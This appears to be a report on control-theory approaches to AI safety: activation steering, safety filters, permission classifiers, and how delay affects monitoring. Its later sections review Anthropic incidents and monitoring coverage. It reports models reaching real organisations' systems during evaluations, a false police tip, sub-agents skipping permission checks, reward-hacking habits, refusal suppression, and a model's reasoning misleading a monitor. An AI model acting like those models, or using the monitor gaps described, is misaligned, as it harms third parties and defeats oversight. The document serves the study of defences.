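The best correction is u = e / (1 + r), where e is the error and r is the penalty. The controller corrects half of the error if r is 1 and 80% if r is 0.25. A higher penalty disturbs the model less but leaves more error. With many layers, the regulator also accounts for how later layers will amplify or reduce each correction.

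The setpoint is a target strength for a feature, such as non-toxicity, along one direction in the activations. At each layer, the controller measures the current strength and scales its correction to the shortfall.

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the measured strength can be from its target. The limit is the sum of what remains of the starting error and the new errors introduced at each layer, including those that arise because the layers are not linear. It is useful only if the steered layers shrink errors. If each steered layer halves the existing error and adds at most 0.1, as in the drift example, the accumulated new error never exceeds 0.2. If each layer instead increased the existing error by 20%, the limit on accumulated new error would be about 19 after 20 layers.

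The bound also depends on how sharply each layer curves away from its straight-line approximation. The researchers estimated this curvature from the largest value they saw in a sample of runs, but another prompt could produce a larger one. The bound held at every layer in their tests of Gemma-2-2B. The theorem is sound, but nobody has proved that its premise holds for every prompt.

The experiments measured toxic responses and truthful answers to misleading questions. A separate multiple-choice test of general knowledge measured side effects:

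| Model | Toxic responses | Knowledge score when reducing toxicity | Truthful answers | Knowledge score when increasing truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 55% → 54% | 51% → 73% | 52% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 66% → 67% | 47% → 66% | 65% → 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 79% → 79% | 55% → 81% | 79% → 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 82% → 83% | 57% → 87% | 83% → 75% |

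Reducing toxicity lowered scores on the knowledge test only slightly, though Gemma's text became noticeably less natural by one automatic measure. Increasing truthfulness lowered the two Qwen models' scores on the knowledge test by at least 7 percentage points.

The researchers also built a PID controller that measured each response as the model generated it, which helps to separate the value of live measurement from the value of planning across layers. It reduced toxicity slightly more than the version with precomputed vectors on Gemma-2-2B (0.80% versus 0.86%) and Llama-3-8B (0.66% versus 0.70%), and much more on Qwen-2.5-14B (0.60% versus 3.52%). LQR did better than both PID versions on all three models. The two PID versions also used different targets, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that feedback alone does not account for the improvement.

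Researchers have since extended the approach beyond text. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies it to a compressed version of a video model's activations, and the method's tracking guarantee weakens as the compression loses information. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) uses both open-loop and closed-loop steering to make action-choosing models less sensitive to irrelevant features of their input.

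### From a direction to a behaviour

The LQR bound limits an error along one direction in the activations. It doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because no proof exists that staying near the target along that direction prevents harmful output. The direction is the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, and a language model's activations contain thousands of numbers that can vary while the position along it stays fixed. For example, the angel and demon roles differ despite having similar positions on the Assistant Axis.

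Skifstad and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap when they used their controller in reverse, to suppress refusals. Without the controller, Gemma-2-9B refused every harmful request in the test. With it, the model refused none of them but gave harmful answers to only 14%. In most of the other cases it neither refused nor did what the request asked, which the researchers call "benign non-refusal". They conclude that not refusing and complying are related but different features in the model.

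In that experiment the gap happened to make the model safer than its refusal rate suggested. In a controller meant to prevent harm, the same gap could hide a failure, because the measured feature could stay on target while the response was dangerous. A separate check on the finished text would still be needed. The experiment also shows that the method is equally suited to removing a safeguard, so its effect on safety depends on who has access to the activations.

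## Replacing an agent's action before harm becomes unavoidable

Backtracking and activation steering correct a response before it has any effect. But when an agent spends money, deletes files or steers a car, each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. Even if every action passes a check on its immediate result, the sequence can lead to harm that no later action can prevent.

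Suppose an assistant manages a bank account and must never let the balance fall below 200. The balance is 500, a rent payment of 250 is due and no income is coming. The assistant proposes to buy something for 80. A one-step check would allow the purchase because the balance would still be 420. But the rent then reduces the balance to 170, and the assistant can no longer prevent this.

Control engineers use "failure set" for the situations to avoid, which here are all balances below 200. The safety margin is the distance from the failure set, here the balance minus 200, and it is negative once failure has occurred. The safe set contains the situations from which some course of action still avoids failure. While the rent is unpaid, that requires a balance of at least 450. A balance of 420 is therefore outside the safe set, even though its safety margin is 220.

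### The best achievable worst margin

*From Refusal to Recovery* builds a safeguard for language-model agents on these ideas. Its central quantity is the value of a situation, which is the smallest margin the agent will have from then on if it does its best to stay safe. Before the purchase, the best plan is to buy nothing. The margin is then 300 until the rent reduces it to 50, so the value is 50. After the purchase, the margin falls from 220 to −30, so the value is −30. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

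Comparing every possible plan would take too long, so the calculation works one step at a time:

Q(situation, action) = min(margin after the action, value of the next situation)

value(situation) = the largest Q among the available actions

| Proposed action | Margin after the action | Value of the next situation | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Spend 40 | 260 | 10 | 10 |
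| Spend 80 | 220 | −30 | −30 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good step can make up for a bad one. For example, margins of 220 and −30 would add up to 190, which looks safe. Taking the minimum instead gives −30, so the good step can't offset the bad one.

If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the formula averages the values of the possible next situations, which can hide a rare disaster. An action that leads to a value of 50 nine times out of ten and −30 otherwise averages 42, so it would pass. Control theorists also have a stricter version that plans for the worst case.

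### How a safety filter uses the value

A safety filter has three parts. The monitor calculates Q for the action the agent proposes. The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q. The switching rule runs the agent's own action if its Q is above 0 and the fallback's action otherwise. In the example, the filter would let the assistant spend 40 but would replace the purchase of 80 with buying nothing. Engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it overrides the agent only when the agent's next action would make failure unavoidable.

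Most existing filters switch in this all-or-nothing way, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), though some make smaller adjustments. One established method uses a control barrier function, a number b that is at least 0 in safe situations. In a simplified form, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies:

b(next) ≥ (1 − c) × b(now)

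Here c is between 0 and 1. If b is a car's distance from a wall and c is 0.5, a car 10 metres away may advance up to 5 metres in the next step. If it does, it may advance up to 2.5 metres in the step after that, and so on, so it never reaches the wall. If the driver asks to advance 8 metres in the first step, the filter reduces the move to 5.

The hard part is finding a suitable b. The safety margin won't work for the bank account, because the rent will reduce the margin by 250 whatever the assistant does. Subtracting the unpaid rent as well solves the problem, because b is then 50 before the purchase and −30 after it, and paying the rent doesn't change it.

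Shielding and the Simplex architecture are closely related ideas. One common form of shielding simulates a backup policy from the situation an action would create, and allows the action only if the backup could stay safe from there. The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and switches to the simple one while that controller can still recover. Du and Chan's proposed nested arrangement divides the work similarly, but its conventional controller runs all the time.

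### Learning a filter from text

Nobody can calculate exact values for every situation that a piece of text might describe. The researchers behind *From Refusal to Recovery* therefore trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate Q from simulated outcomes. They call the result ReGuard. To use standard training methods, they had to give the immediate margin a little extra weight:

Q = 0.01 × margin after the action + 0.99 × min(margin after the action, value of the next situation)

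This makes distant failures look less serious. If the rent is due immediately after the purchase of 80, Q is −27.5 instead of −30, and the filter still blocks the purchase. If the rent is due 13 steps later, Q is slightly above 0 and the filter allows the purchase, although failure is just as certain.

In the main experiment, models steered a simulated car past two obstacles at constant speed. At each step they read a description of the car's position and chose left, right or straight on. Some runs neither reached the goal nor failed:

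| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy that had perfect information. The general-purpose models are a weak comparison because they are now old and were not trained for the task. ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. It wrongly flagged 1% of the actions from which its fallback could recover and missed 44% of those from which it could not.

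The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter on three other driving models. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. This version could only stop the simulation, and it had the lowest failure rate because stopped runs did not count as crashes. A moving car can't be stopped this way. The Llama Guard version did not help the models reach the goal more often, whereas ReGuard gave all three their highest success rates.

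Adding a recovery policy to the Llama Guard version made little difference, even though one of the policies tested reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. A monitor that looks one step ahead often raised the alarm when it was too late to turn. This is the paper's best evidence that a monitor needs to detect when failure becomes unavoidable, and that a good recovery policy cannot make up for a late alarm.

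In the shopping experiment, an agent had an overfull cart, a budget of $50 and at most five removals before checkout. If it wasted removals on cheap items, it could no longer get under budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to establish a difference.

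In the driver-assistance experiment, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B, when the driver's intended action looked unsafe:

| Simulated driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

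ReGuard received the correct steering direction, so the driving experiment mainly tested whether its wording persuaded the driver. In a version with advice at every step, the untrained model received the same direction and succeeded nearly as often with the ordinary driver (82.4%, against 84.9% after training). Training made more difference with the driver who needed urgency, raising success from 42.9% to 53.3%.

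### The premises of the guarantee

A short argument proves that a filter using exact values prevents failure. If the current value is above 0, at least one action has a Q above 0, and the fallback will choose such an action if the agent does not. A Q above 0 means that both the margin after the action and the value of the next situation are above 0, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a similar result for rules about the order and timing of events. The guarantee holds whatever the agent tries to do, but it depends on several premises besides a safe starting point and a correctly defined failure set.

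The filter has to know the correct state, which here is the real balance, including payments that have not cleared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, lists up-to-date estimates of the state, with justified error limits, among the requirements. A language-model agent usually works from text that may be out of date or incomplete and that rarely comes with such limits.

The filter also needs a correct model of the dynamics, meaning what each action will do. Effects are easy to predict for a rent payment but hard to predict for a command that runs an unfamiliar script, or for advice that a person may ignore.

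**Exact value function.** A learned value function is only an estimate, so it does not meet this premise, and ReGuard's 44% miss rate shows how large the error can be. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a theorem with a weaker requirement, which allows any fallback as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed. For the bank account, the fallback could be to spend nothing until the rent is paid, and the monitor could predict its success with one subtraction. A simple fallback may rule out some harmless actions, such as buying something that the assistant could return in time, but its success is much easier to predict correctly.

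The fallback must be available and start before harm becomes unavoidable. *Physical AI* adds that the system needs rules for returning control to the agent without constantly switching between the agent and the fallback. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic that transfers control between redundant systems can itself fail.

The state and the dynamics can be known well enough in narrow settings, such as an account with a reliable ledger and a fixed list of payments. Usually neither is known that well for an agent that browses the web or runs arbitrary code. *From Refusal to Recovery* therefore offers no formal guarantee for ReGuard. It suggests that conformal prediction could add a statistical guarantee afterwards, but this would cover only situations like those in the calibration sample. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports harm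 reliably, which few agent tasks have.

### Whether refusal is always safe

Many safeguards default to refusal, on the assumption that a system that does nothing does no harm. This holds when a user asks a chatbot for weapon instructions. It also holds for the bank account, because buying nothing leaves 250 after the rent.

Refusal is safe only when the situation stays out of the failure set without further action. If the balance had started at 440, doing nothing would leave 190, so the assistant would have to act, perhaps by moving money from a savings account. Similarly, a shopping cart that is over budget stays over budget unless the agent removes something, and a car heading for an obstacle will hit it unless something steers it away.

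*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) defines this condition precisely using a recovery set, a group of states in which a given policy can keep the system indefinitely. For example, an aircraft stopped on the ground can stay there under a policy of doing nothing. That policy works poorly in the air, so the paper's controller restricts normal operation to keep a safe fallback available at all times, even if the main position estimate becomes unreliable.

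According to the same paper, a carelessly executed fallback can create additional hazards. An assistant that moves savings without permission may do something the user would never have approved. These risks are a reason to prefer refusal over a fallback that takes action, and refusal is probably best for an agent whose files will not change while it waits. But tasks with a deadline or a dangerous halfway point need a fallback that the designer has prepared in advance.

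### Claude Code's auto mode as a safety filter

Claude Code's auto mode resembles a safety filter because a classifier judges each action before it runs. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for another route, so safety after a block depends partly on the agent that proposed the blocked action.

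Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, describes several changes since launch. In most sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier", which is less useful for finding a safer route than a written reason would be. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve a retry. If refusals accumulate when nobody is available to ask, Claude Code no longer ends the program, and the agent continues working without running the blocked action.

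Other changes give the classifier better information about the state. When a command would discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether any exists and shows the classifier the result. The classifier also blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier cannot see. The agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path. This is sensible because the classifier gets the missing information instead of having to guess.

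Anthropic published a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate on its employees' actions, and a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. It also reported that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users mostly choose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they do in each.

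An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

### Rules that the classifier never receives

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this with 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. A safety filter's guarantee covers only the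 actions it checks, so even a perfect classifier would leave this gap.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two rivals, Codex and Qwen Code. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without mentioning that only their own files were meant. The researchers then added a sentence that stated the permitted scope and had the classifiers judge the same actions again:

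| Test of auto mode | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original decisions | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions judged again | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the scope stated | 8% | 2% |

These rates are far above Anthropic's because the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. The figures from Yang and colleagues are also imprecise, because they rest on 24 actions that went too far, of which the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 on three occasions. Stating the scope still had a large effect, which appeared in all three products. Without a stated scope, the monitor has no definition of the failure set.

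Replacing the usual classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Opus declined to carry out the second, more careful check. Claude Code blocks an action when the check returns no verdict, so blocks of legitimate actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Codex's switching rule was partly at fault. When the scope was stated, Codex's checker correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

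Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In 384 complete reruns, no agent proposed an action outside that scope, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But the added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will probably leave out some of the rules they need.

### Running the command before approving it

Even with a complete set of rules, a classifier that reads only a command cannot tell what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it does only that, but in another it also deletes the source code, because each project's own files define what "clean" means.

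The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox with the network switched off. It gives a separate model a short report of the files that changed and any protected data the command read or tried to send. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run secretly destroyed files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command:

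| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver without a report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode ran with another company's agent and classifier models here, so its figures do not describe Anthropic's usual configuration. The comparison between predicted and observed effects is more informative. Using predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as using observed effects, but it left the approver too uncertain to approve the harmless commands. A trial run measures what a command does, so the filter does not have to rely on an assumption about how the system will respond.

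The timing of the judgement also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. Harm still occurred in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, its harm rate was slightly higher than with no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), while Caper reduced the rate to 6.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute YoloFS's poor result to passwords and keys that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them.

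Caper's rollback has the same limit, because it restores only files inside the sandbox. Caper therefore cannot fully try a command that needs the real network. Each trial also covers only one command, so it shows the state that follows but not how good that state is. A trial of the 80 purchase would show a balance of 420, but the approver would still have to work out that the rent was due.

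## The delay between a failure and its correction

Caper can undo a command's effects because it examines them before they leave the sandbox. Most other safeguards detect a failure only after it has affected something outside, and the delay ranges from seconds to many months. Delay limits how strongly a feedback loop can correct an error without making it worse. It also leaves time for irreversible harm.

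### How delay limits a correction

In the earlier drift example, the controller subtracted half of an error it had only just measured. Suppose instead that each measurement is d steps old when the controller uses it:

x(next) = x − k × x(d steps ago)

Here k is the strength of the correction. The table starts with a sudden error of 1 and no further push.

| Step | No delay, k = 0.5 | Three steps late, k = 0.5 | Three steps late, k = 0.1 |
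|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.25 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

With a three-step delay and k = 0.5, the error returns to 0 by step 5. But the controller is still working from readings of 1, so it keeps lowering the error until it reaches −1.25. The next swing is larger, reaching 1.5. The gentler correction is slow but doesn't overshoot.

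The error dies out only if k is positive and less than

2 × sin(π / (4d + 2))

with the angle in radians. The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the error swings back and forth for ever without growing or shrinking. If the swing has a height of 1 and advances by an angle θ each step, the change from one step to the next has a height of 2 × sin(θ/2). The correction produces that change, so k must equal 2 × sin(θ/2). The timing must match too. The change belongs halfway between two steps, so the measurement behind it is d + ½ steps old, and the swing sustains itself when that age is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2. This gives θ = π/(2d + 1), and substituting it into the expression for k gives the formula.

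A correction below this limit can still overshoot before it settles. To avoid overshooting at all, k must be no larger than d^d / (d + 1)^(d + 1), which is a much stricter condition:

| Delay in steps | Error dies out if k is below | No overshoot if k is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

Delayed feedback therefore has to be weaker, which leaves more of a persistent error uncorrected. If a steady push adds 0.1 to x at each step, x settles at 0.1/k. Without delay, a k of 0.5 held x at 0.2. With a delay of ten steps, k must stay below 0.15, so x cannot settle below about 0.67.

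The calculation is exact for a single number and a proportional correction. Among AI safeguards, it best fits repeated adjustments to a threshold. If a team adjusts a filter every week using reports that are four weeks old, the limit is about 0.35. Trying to correct half of the reported error each week will therefore make the filter swing between too strict and too lax. The team could instead make one full correction and wait until its effect appears in the reports. Blocking an action or closing an account is not a proportional correction, so the main problem with delay there is the harm that happens in the meantime.

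### Deployed loops in order of delay

| When the loop acts | Example | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action runs | Classifier on tool calls | Nothing outside the model |
| During a response | Streaming classifier | The user has read the first part |
| After a response or action | Offline review of transcripts | The action has taken effect |
| At account review | Nightly grouping of flags | Many conversations have finished |
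| At retraining | New classifier or new weights | Many people have used the same weakness |

If an agent sends ten messages a minute, a loop that takes one minute to respond allows ten bad messages, while a nightly review could allow up to 14,400. A faster loop helps most when the messages cannot be recalled.

Some late corrections fully reverse the damage. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the weights saved before the model had learned these habits, then changed the training tasks. This worked because the saved copy contained everything that needed restoring, but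 restoring weights cannot undo a model's effects on the outside world.

A loop can also slow down as its workload grows. If 100 training tasks arrive each week and reviewers can check 80, the backlog reaches 200 tasks after ten weeks, and a new task then waits two and a half weeks. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when it was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer.

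### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from another machine. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. The models ran without the classifiers that guard Anthropic's released products, which is normal when measuring what a model can do.

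Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It affected 15 outside systems in about an hour. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript.

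Each of these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor with an hour's delay could still have stopped them partway through. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the activity.

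The office of US Representative Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. In that incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

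Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million transcripts only after finding this incident. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the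 models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

A separate incident came to light much faster. AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a cybersecurity test. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets, according to a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). AISI reported this on 4 August, about a week later, which was still too late for the people and organisations the models had targeted.

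### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

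Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, but Anthropic's report says 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip had never reached the police.

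The spam marking probably prevented most of the possible harm, and Anthropic had no control over it. If an investigator had acted on the tip in July, nothing Anthropic did in September could have returned the wasted time or spared the victim's family false hope. The model could cause this failure without disobeying, because a fixed list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of. A check on each submission could have caught it if the checker's rules did not have the same gap.

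| Event | Date | Date of discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of the other three | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

In all three cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the failure. Once Anthropic started looking for break-ins, it stopped the evaluations the same day.

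### What Anthropic changed in August and October

By 31 August, Anthropic had added a classifier to its cybersecurity evaluations. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This moves the correction from months after the action to just before it. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk reinforcement learning, adapted so that training would not reward a model for evading it.

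The company also now writes boundaries in its prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim gives the model a reason to think that any real system it encounters is simulated, whereas an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. Anthropic's experiments partly support this change. When researchers added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcripts that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But instructions are still an open-loop measure, and the police tip shows how easily they can omit the action that matters.

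Other changes make a model less likely to have a reason to leave the test. Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must verify the isolation before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is impossible. Throughout the exercise, they must run a monitor that is given the permitted scope and can end the exercise.

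On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed the false tip and cases of models working around restrictions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also moved some public evaluations offline, stopped others and began to transfer its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. Fortune reports that Anthropic was also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

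Turning off the internet is a sensible open-loop measure here. It requires no sensor, acts without delay, and prevents a class of irreversible harm while the company improves a slower feedback loop. However, it makes some evaluations less realistic, and it works only if the connection is really off, which was the assumption that failed in the earlier tests.

### After-the-fact and blocking monitors

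Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring of the company's internal AI use from blocking interventions. The monitoring examines activity afterwards, while blocking interventions include sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action. The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is the right division for judging a slow monitor. A monitor that takes a week to detect a problem can still limit the damage if a model sabotages an experiment, but if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the monitor can only help prevent a second copy.

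The asynchronous system uses two older Claude models to read samples of internal traffic. ai.rud.is lists how much of each kind they cover:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Response | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
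| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for review by hand.

Sampling also adds delay. If a monitor samples each exchange independently, the first one it reads is, on average, the fourth at a sampling rate of 25% and the 500th at 0.2%. At the lower rate, a misbehaving agent has an even chance of completing about 346 exchanges before the monitor reads any of them. The monitor must then recognise the problem. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

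Some activity was outside the system altogether. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of this only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to check this against. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

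The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an even longer failure, in which the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, which might have revealed the failure. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. A later review of the stored conversations flagged 62 that were not part of authorised safety testing and found no concerning misuse. A simple way to detect such a fault sooner would be to send a known test request through each channel every day and raise an alarm if nothing blocks it.

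### How the monitors perform on the known incidents

In September, Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the break-ins:

| Safeguard | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for evaluations | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Auto mode's classifiers | Would have blocked two of the three |
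| New offline monitors that read written reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitors missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. A longer delay would not have helped, because the monitors already had the whole transcript. In another Anthropic experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the output of each tool call as coming from a real system when researchers showed it to them without the preceding context. A monitor that first judged the outputs alone might therefore be harder to mislead.

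These results are useful but weak evidence about future incidents, because Anthropic designed the new blocking monitors in response to the same behaviour and had only a few incidents to test them on. The tests also did not measure how often the monitors would interrupt harmless work. The same limitations apply to the tools Anthropic described in October, which blocked every case in that month's disclosure.

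In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi questions Anthropic's case for reversible threats. As thezvi reads it, the case depends on a model having to think about causing serious harm so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. Yet Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is partly out of date, since Anthropic now blocks such actions in real time and has extended offline monitoring to most internal use of agents. But it is still evidence against the claim that the monitoring in place before July would have revealed a problem.

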